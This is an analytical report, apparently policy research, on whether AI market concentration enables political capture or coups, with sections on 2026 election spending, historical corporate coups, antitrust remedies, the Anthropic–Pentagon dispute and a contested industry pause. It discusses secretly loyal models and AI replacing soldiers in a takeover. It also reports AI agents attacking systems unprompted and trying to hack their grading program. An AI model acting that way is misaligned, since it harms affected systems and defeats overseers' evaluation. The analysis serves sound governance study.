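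However, a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry was and how concentrated its lobbying was. Both findings can be true, because the merger study follows companies through a sudden change, while McCarty and Shahshahani compare whole industries. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, which discusses an earlier version of the merger study, points out that much lobbying goes unreported and that spending is a poor measure of influence. Cowgill and his colleagues have good evidence that companies try harder to influence the government after merging, but they did not measure whether the companies succeeded.

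### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies have lobbied more as their industry has grown. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The industry and its backers then spent far more on the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

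The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related non-profit (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit could not spend its money on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

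*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how Leading the Future also wanted to make an example of lawmakers who regulated AI. The group's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, and the spending against him may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

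By then the public had turned against the industry, largely because of data centres, and the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

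Some of the industry's results look much better. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won. But a super PAC can achieve a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. For example, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

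Fairshake's experience also suggests that AI companies could not have won just by spending more. Fairshake had taken credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and other lawmakers had reason to fear that it would target them too. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. This matters for Zingales's theory because a threat can influence politicians without much spending only while they believe it.

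The elections are still weak evidence that the AI industry lacks influence. Donations to safe candidates may buy access to people who will sit in Congress for years, and companies can also appeal to the president. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, but it gave opponents of state regulation some of what Congress had refused them. Nobody has shown that donations led to the order, and the president had his own reasons to favour the industry.

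It is also unclear how much of this spending has to do with market power. Andreessen and Horowitz are rich investors who could have made the same donations even if no AI company had dominated its market. The companies also disagreed about regulation, so some of their spending offset their competitors' spending, which would not be a problem for a single dominant company.

### Companies that profited from coups

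A company that loses an election campaign loses money, but it can regain property a government has taken from it if a coup removes that government. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), by Oeindrila Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu, examines multinational companies whose property foreign governments had nationalised, and secret decisions by US officials to authorise coups against those governments. The cases included Iran and Guatemala in the 1950s and Chile in the early 1970s.

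Dube, Kaplan and Naidu used declassified documents to find out when officials approved each coup plan, then compared the companies' share prices with the prices expected from general stock market movements. Shares in a company that had lost all its property in the country rose by an extra 9% in the four days after an authorisation, and by more than 13% over sixteen days. Approval should have had no effect on prices if nobody outside the government knew about the plan. The secret authorisations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups themselves.

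The most likely explanation is that people with inside information bought shares. Prices did not react in the same way to the plans against Cuba, which were widely known and badly carried out, so traders seem to have distinguished good information from bad.

The study shows that the companies' shareholders profited, but not that the companies caused the coups. US officials also had Cold War reasons to remove these governments, and the companies did not use force themselves. The companies had been unable to stop the nationalisations, which suggests that they had limited control over the governments. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu also chose cases in which the United States had authorised a coup, so their results cannot show how often a coup follows when a company loses its property.

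The study is more useful as evidence about motives. Investors appear to have welcomed the overthrow of governments that threatened their profits, so shareholders may not stop a company from supporting a coup.

### Companies that helped others take power

ITT, an American company that owned most of Chile's telephone network, offered the US government $1 million in 1970 to help stop Salvador Allende from becoming president. According to the US Senate's report *Covert Action in Chile* (1975), the government did not take the money, but the CIA had advised ITT on how to pass funds to one of Allende's opponents during the election. Allende took office anyway, and the Chilean armed forces overthrew him three years later. ITT could not have carried out the coup itself because it had no soldiers.

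German companies played a more important part in the rise of a dictatorship, though historians disagree about when. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth examined companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a company as connected to the Nazi party if its executives or board members had given the party money or political support. About one company in seven was connected, including many of the largest. Between January and March 1933, as Hitler took office and began to dismantle German democracy, the connected companies' shares outperformed those of other companies by 5% to 8%.

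The rise in share prices shows that investors expected connected companies to do well under the new government, but not whether the companies' support had put Hitler in power. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January. About three weeks later, Hitler and Hermann Göring met leading industrialists in Berlin and raised roughly three million Reichsmarks for the March election. The chemical company IG Farben gave 400,000, more than any other donor. This money helped Hitler keep and extend his power, but it came too late to explain his appointment. The historian Henry Ashby Turner argued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that most large companies had given the Nazis little before then and had preferred conservative parties.

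The German case is now part of the debate over antitrust law. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that monopolies and cartels helped fascism there. He says a concentrated economy can leave many people poor and angry enough to want a strong leader, and a few huge companies then make useful allies for him. *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), by the legal scholar Daniel Crane, tests this claim using business histories and the records of American officials who broke up German companies after the war. It focuses on IG Farben, which dominated the German chemical industry.

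Crane found little support for the idea that monopolies put Hitler in office. But he thinks IG Farben's dominance helped the Nazis consolidate their power and prepare for war. The regime needed synthetic fuel and rubber, and it could deal with one company more easily than with dozens of competitors, some of which might have refused. Wu and Crane therefore disagree mainly about whether monopolies helped Hitler come to power, and much less about whether concentrated industry was useful to him afterwards.

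The German case alone is not enough to show whether monopoly makes dictatorship more likely. Germany had also lost a war, and about six million Germans were out of work in 1932. The United States also had very large companies and mass unemployment then, but it remained a democracy. A proper test of Wu's theory would compare many countries with different levels of economic concentration, including those where democracy survived.

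Companies that help a leader take power also risk losing control of him. Zingales describes Russia's shift from a system in which rich businessmen controlled politics, under Boris Yeltsin, to one in which the ruler decides who gets rich, under Vladimir Putin. Because Putin controlled the police and the courts, being Russia's richest man did little to protect Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Police arrested him in 2003, and the state went on to dismantle his oil company, Yukos.

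### The company that governed Bengal

The English East India Company is the clearest case of a company that took power for itself. It began in 1600 with a trade monopoly that was supposed to last fifteen years. When Parliament licensed a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the new company to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for another monopoly. It kept at least part of its monopoly until 1833 through more lobbying and bribes. Zingales uses this history to show how money and political power can reinforce each other for more than two centuries.

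The East India Company had an army in India, and by 1764 it effectively ruled Bengal. It monopolised the grain trade there and prohibited local merchants from storing rice, and Bengalis could neither vote it out nor take their business elsewhere. A drought struck in 1769, and a year later the company raised an already heavy land tax. According to Zingales, one in three Bengalis starved, more than ten million people.

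In Britain, the East India Company faced a strong state with its own army, so it lobbied, lent money and paid bribes. It could conquer Bengal partly because the Mughal Empire, which had ruled much of India, was losing control of its provinces. Its history is therefore better evidence that a company can seize power where the state is weak than that a dominant one can overthrow a strong state. The company also got its monopoly from the English Crown, so it did not start as an ordinary business that outgrew its government.

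Later companies usually left government to others. In the early twentieth century, the United Fruit Company dominated banana exports from several Latin American countries and greatly influenced their politics. Zingales calls these "banana republics" a modified version of company rule because they still had their own governments, at least formally.

Even the East India Company depended on people who could turn against it. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 many of them rebelled. British forces suppressed the rebellion, and in 1858 the British government took over the company's territories.

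### How AI could change the record

None of these companies could replace the people a seizure of power required. The firms that profited from coups relied on governments and soldiers, and Hitler's donors relied on a political movement with millions of voters. The East India Company hired its own army but could not guarantee that it would obey. Zingales writes that in most autocracies, control of the armed forces depends heavily on soldiers' personal loyalty and on the rewards a leader can credibly promise them. A company can pay for these rewards, but soldiers may still refuse, or accept a better offer.

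If AI systems could do soldiers' work, a company might be able to build them to obey it. No company in the past had that option, so the rarity of corporate coups is weak evidence that they will remain rare. There is also no historical evidence that such a coup would succeed, because nobody has tried to rule a country with an army of machines.

A company's market share would also be a poor guide to this danger. Dominating internet search or online shopping makes a company rich, but rich companies in the past still needed soldiers they didn't control to seize power. A smaller company that supplied most of an army's AI could be much more dangerous, even without a monopoly in any consumer market. Market power would matter mainly if it helped a company become that supplier, for example by paying for a large capability lead or by leaving the army with no other supplier.

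AI may increase a company's political influence most when the company helps someone else take or keep power. IG Farben could supply a dictator with fuel and rubber, but he still needed soldiers and officials. An AI company might supply substitutes for both, so its decision to help or refuse could determine whether a leader succeeded in staying in power illegally.

Political spending might give little warning of any of this. In Callander, Foarta and Sugaya's model, a company far ahead of its rivals pays less for political protection because it no longer needs it. A frontier company that cut its lobbying after a large jump in capability might have lost interest in politics, or it might no longer need the government's help.

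## Would antitrust action make a seizure of power less likely?

Antitrust action could close off some of the ways a company might become powerful enough to threaten a government. It would do much less about a sudden lead in AI capabilities, or about a president who wants obedient AI. It may also have drawbacks. Some safety researchers think more competition would make AI companies less careful, and a weaker company may find it harder to refuse a government's demands.

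### What each tool could block

The AI Now Institute wants regulators to examine the whole AI industry, from data centres to products, instead of judging one product at a time. Antitrust authorities have several tools for this, and each would hinder a different way of seizing power.

Merger control lets an authority block a purchase before it happens, such as a frontier company buying its closest rival or the firm that makes an army's drones. Blocking the purchase of a rival would also preserve a competitor whose experts might find a secret loyalty in the company's models. But a company can get much of what a merger would give it without one. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had been training its own large models, and paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review the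 deal as a merger, then cleared it. Merger control also can't stop a company from building a lead by itself.

A break-up forces a company to sell part of its business. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which a company builds its own robots. If the AI and the factories had separate owners, a plotter would need other companies' help. But the timing would matter, because in the scenario the chief executive attacks in response to an attempted break-up. Unlike an oil company's refineries, which have to be divided in a split, a frontier AI company's best model could be copied in full to both halves. Neither half would then have exclusive access to the model, and each would have fewer chips and researchers to build the next one.

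Separation permanently bars a company from being in two lines of business at once. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned a coal mine could overcharge or delay other mines. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute discuss similar rules for chips, cloud computing and AI models. A cloud company with no model of its own would have no competitive reason to deny chips to AI developers. A developer plotting to seize power would also depend on an outside company that could switch off the machines. That protection would disappear if developers could build their own data centres, as xAI has done in Memphis.

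Courts can also order a dominant company to share data with its rivals or give them access to its services. This could reduce the danger of one group having capabilities that nobody else has, but only if the company had to share those capabilities. Search records, for example, help a rival build a search engine but would not help a government resist an attack by a far more capable AI system. Defenders would need access to a comparable model, and authorities cannot order a company to share a model they do not know exists.

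### What the FTC found about partnerships

Limits on partnerships would apply when a large company gains influence over a smaller one without buying it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the US Justice Department, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff used the commission's power to demand confidential information and published their findings in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

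The cloud companies had obtained large ownership stakes, a share of revenue and commitments to spend on their clouds. They also had varying rights to be consulted, control some decisions and be the exclusive supplier of some services. They received technical and business information that outsiders could not get.

The FTC's staff warned that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the developers to change cloud provider. The staff described these as possible effects and did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law.

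A cloud company's access to information about its AI partner could help or hinder a seizure of power. The cloud company's leaders might get the partner's best model before the public had heard of it. But a developer that wanted to hide a large capability lead would also have to hide it from the cloud company. Banning partnerships would remove that observer and cut off the money that helped OpenAI and Anthropic challenge older companies.

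### What American courts have ordered so far

US judges have been reluctant to use the strongest antitrust remedies, such as breakups. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal enforcers have tried and failed three times to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

The antitrust case most relevant to AI is about Google's search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also asked that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

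In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, partly because ChatGPT and similar products had begun to compete with search engines. He instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and required Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. The ban also covers Google's Gemini app, so Google cannot use exclusive deals to give its AI assistant the advantage its search engine had.

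Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

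A second case concerns the technology websites use to sell advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this market, but in an order made public in September 2026 she declined to break up the business. She instead imposed limits on Google's ability to favour itself over rivals, which Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* calls "behavioral fixes". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law without taking away the means it used. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

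The FTC has done worse against Meta. It sued in 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which regulators had allowed. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved Meta still had a monopoly, though the AI Now Institute had counted the Google and Meta cases among "major legal wins" that June. In October 2026 the FTC asked an appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) describes its arguments). Meta replies that the FTC's definition of the market as keeping up with friends is out of date. It says friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

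These cases could affect who can afford to compete in AI, and the search ruling already limits how Google distributes Gemini. But none of them is about who has the most capable model, and all have been slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, and the appeal is still undecided more than six years later, whereas the capability lead that safety researchers fear could open in a few months.

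### Equal sales, unequal capability

Even a fast antitrust authority could overlook such a lead if it measured only sales. Authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000.

Suppose five AI companies each have 20% of sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, would be 5 × 20², or 2,000. US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A merger between two of the five would raise the index to 2,800, and the authorities would probably object.

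Now suppose that AI capability doubles every three months and that one of the five companies is six months ahead. Its best system, which it has not released, is four times as capable as its rivals' best systems. The index is still 2,000, because an unreleased system has no sales. It would also be 2,000 if the company were a year ahead and its system 16 times as capable.

A lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubled only once a year, a company six months ahead would have a system about 1.4 times as capable as the others. An acceleration in AI research could therefore turn a modest lead into a large one without changing the index.

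"Four times as capable" could mean that a system completes tasks four times as long, which may not make it four times as dangerous. Nobody knows how big a gap in task length would let a company defeat a government. The index can also be high when competing models are equally good. It would be 8,200 if one company had 90% of chatbot sales and its only competitor had 10%.

Authorities could measure capability directly, but they would often have no legal basis for acting on what they found. Google argues in its search appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government disputes that Google competed on the merits, but the principle is well established. Antitrust law is supposed to encourage companies to pull ahead by doing better research. A company would break the law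 only if it gained or kept a monopoly by improper means, such as exclusive contracts that kept its rivals from getting chips.

Antitrust could probably do most to prevent a dangerous lead by protecting access to chips. Even automated research needs chips, so if several companies can buy enough of them, the first to automate its research is more likely to have competitors close behind. But that access would have to be in place beforehand, because a lawsuit over it could easily last longer than the period in which the lead mattered.

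### Whether competition makes companies careless

Some safety researchers are wary of more competition because if a company spends three months checking a new model for secret loyalties, its rivals have three months to overtake it. The more rivals it has, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the checks.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams generally makes a disaster more likely, and so does letting the teams know how far their rivals have got. The danger is smaller when skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a team with a large lead can be careful and still win.

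The model is about accidents with powerful AI, but many of the same precautions protect against coups. Testing for hidden behaviour and recording who gives an AI model its instructions both take time, so a company in a hurry could neglect them. Antitrust authorities therefore face an awkward choice, because the lead that gives a company time for these precautions could also make it capable of a takeover.

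Evidence from another industry suggests that it is reasonable to worry that competition could weaken safety. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle inspections in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted lenient inspections even though the public needed strict ones. AI companies' customers want some kinds of safety, because a model that leaks their data costs them money. They have less reason to pay extra for protection against a coup, because that protection would benefit everyone, including those who hadn't paid for it.

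Critics of Big Tech can reply that dominant companies race too. Google had about 90% of the search market when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the following February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The AI Now Institute says companies rushed inaccurate and insecure products to market in 2024.

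Google's hurry is evidence for both sides. A new competitor caused it, as the safety researchers would expect, but a 90% market share did not make Google feel safe enough to take its time. A monopolist would slow down only if it were confident that nobody could catch up, and even if the United States had only one AI company, that company would still have Chinese competitors. Allowing mergers in the hope of making companies more careful would therefore be risky, because it would certainly leave fewer companies able to inspect or resist the leader and might not make the leader more careful.

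### When a company refuses the government

Critics of stronger antitrust policy can argue that it would weaken companies that might otherwise refuse to build the AI a president would need to seize power. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested how much such a refusal can achieve.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Both uses would also help someone planning a coup.

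Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said the department had "many other vendors" who would never hold a veto over it.

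Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows.

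The government had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company brought two cases, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it and had no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

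In the case about the other law, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it limits what its product will do, even if its motives are good, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

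On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Until the court decides, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses it objected to, but it did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. Competition weakened the refusal because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, refusing would have mattered more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to compel it. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If her reading of the ruling's effect is right, other companies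 will be less likely to refuse.

The dispute gives only limited support to the idea that antitrust would remove this check. To refuse the Pentagon, Anthropic needed enough other customers to survive without it, but it did not need market power. Even so, Lin cited unchallenged evidence that the government's measures could have cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Breaking up a much larger company could leave several firms that are similarly independent, though a small developer that depended on military contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

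How a government uses antitrust law may matter more than how strict the law is. A president who controlled the Justice Department could drop cases against companies that cooperated and pursue cases against those that did not. Lin concluded that officials had used a national security law to make an example of a critic, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

### Whether a private veto is any better

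Supporters of the government reply that a company with a veto over military operations is itself an unaccountable power. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His employer, the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government. The appeals court's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic makes almost the same complaint about the government in its petition, which says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

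Thayer has a point, because voters cannot remove Amodei, and a different chief executive might obstruct a lawful operation for selfish reasons. The department also worried that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or parameters, and a company would need that kind of control to install a secret loyalty. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and had no technical means of enforcing its contract there. The appeals court answered that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic would decide how to train them. Both courts can be right, because a company may have a great deal of control over future versions of a model even if it has none over the version already deployed.

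It is still easier to hold a company to account for an open refusal than for a hidden loyalty. The Pentagon knew what Anthropic's contract prohibited, could argue about it in public and could buy from someone else. These checks would weaken if the armed forces came to depend on one supplier, and antitrust could help prevent that by keeping several suppliers in business.

Thayer also relies on the law to rule out abuses. Tom Davidson thinks US law might permit an army of robots that obeys only the president. If it does, a company that agreed to "all lawful uses" would have no grounds in its contract for refusing to help build one.

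## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

A company that takes time over safety can lose ground to its rivals, so many safety researchers want frontier companies to slow down together. But rivals who agree to hold back their products risk violating antitrust law. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies spoke in favour of slowing AI development, and within a week four consumers sued the companies over it.

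### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" but does not apply to decisions a company makes alone. Anthropic can delay a model by two months for any reason, but it might break the law if it agrees with OpenAI that both will wait.

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts judge most agreements by their overall effect. Under this "rule of reason", a judge weighs the harm to competition against benefits such as lower costs or better products. An agreement between two companies to share a laboratory and develop a new chip would probably be legal. A few kinds of agreement are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If rivals have fixed prices or agreed to limit their output, the court rules against them without considering their reasons, because such agreements rarely help customers.

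Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because the companies would be promising each other not to develop or sell products that customers want, which looks like a limit on output. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the US antitrust agencies in 2026 that cooperation between AI companies can help competition, but it listed restricted output and suppressed innovation among the harms to look for.

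Authorities have previously pursued rivals for agreeing to slow down a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to make diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required. Unlike the car makers, who held back technology that would have protected the public, AI companies would say they were holding back something dangerous. American courts may not allow that defence.

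### Why safety may not be a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to have an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which required clients to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition in their field was too dangerous, even if they were right.

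AI companies that agreed to pause would make much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from an AI company. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the companies would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger. No court has decided whether scale makes a difference.

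The ruling leaves room for some cooperation on safety. If companies jointly develop a better test for hidden behaviour, their customers get more reliable products, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about exemptions suggests. The legal risk is higher when companies agree on when to build or release a model than when they agree on how to test one.

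### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers understand the danger and have reduced it to an agreed level.

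Suppose company A's model fails the test. In the voluntary version, A stops and tells the public, and company B decides whether to stop too. This carries little legal risk because B has promised nothing, but B has a good reason to continue, since it could take A's customers. Felstead notes that no company paused in response to the 2023 open letter.

In the contractual version, B has promised in advance to stop if A's model fails. A can now be careful without falling behind B, but the two companies have agreed to restrict output, and a court might find the contract illegal without considering whether the model was dangerous.

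In the last version, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which runs the tests and decides when everyone must stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, since A and B have made no direct promise to each other, but A's failure would still keep B's product off the market. Separate contracts do not always persuade a court that rivals acted independently. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five publishers, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

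A pause needs firm commitments, a way to check that everyone has stopped, and penalties for anyone who hasn't. Cartels need the same things, because each member can gain by secretly selling more than it promised. In the 1990s, companies that made lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on how much each would sell and reported their monthly sales to one member. Anyone who sold too much was supposed to make up for it by buying from a member that had sold too little. A well-designed AI pause would also have quotas, reports and penalties, and each would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

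The companies' motives would not settle the matter either. A slowdown could cost them sales, which would suggest they were sincere. But it could also be profitable, because customers would keep paying for existing models while the companies spent less on developing new ones. A regulator would have to ask whether the limits went further than the danger required, and the companies would hold much of the information needed to answer that.

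### From a staff letter to Amodei's plan

The companies' own researchers were discussing a slowdown before their chief executives took it up. In June 2026 Felstead responded to an essay from Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, which said Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. According to Fortune (2026), it said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

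Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Models had since become capable enough to study, he wrote, and an extra year or two of research before they reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

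Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

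He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but advance more slowly and use the time to make them safer. His plan had three steps. Anthropic would first let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

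Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had said the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

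### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who would get less for their money.

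The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' responses as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence against the companies, arguing that people who ask for protection from antitrust law know their plans might violate it. As Stan points out, they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Sincere concerns would not be a defence if the court treats the alleged agreement as illegal per se.

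The statements are better evidence that the companies wanted to coordinate than that they had agreed to slow down. Amodei described only the outside evaluators as an existing Anthropic commitment, and he said coordination would need the government's help. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies because it confirms joint work, but if that work was on safety testing, a court would probably judge it by its overall effect on competition. The plaintiffs also need evidence of more than similar behaviour. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that such behaviour by rivals is not enough to suggest a conspiracy, since each may have acted independently.

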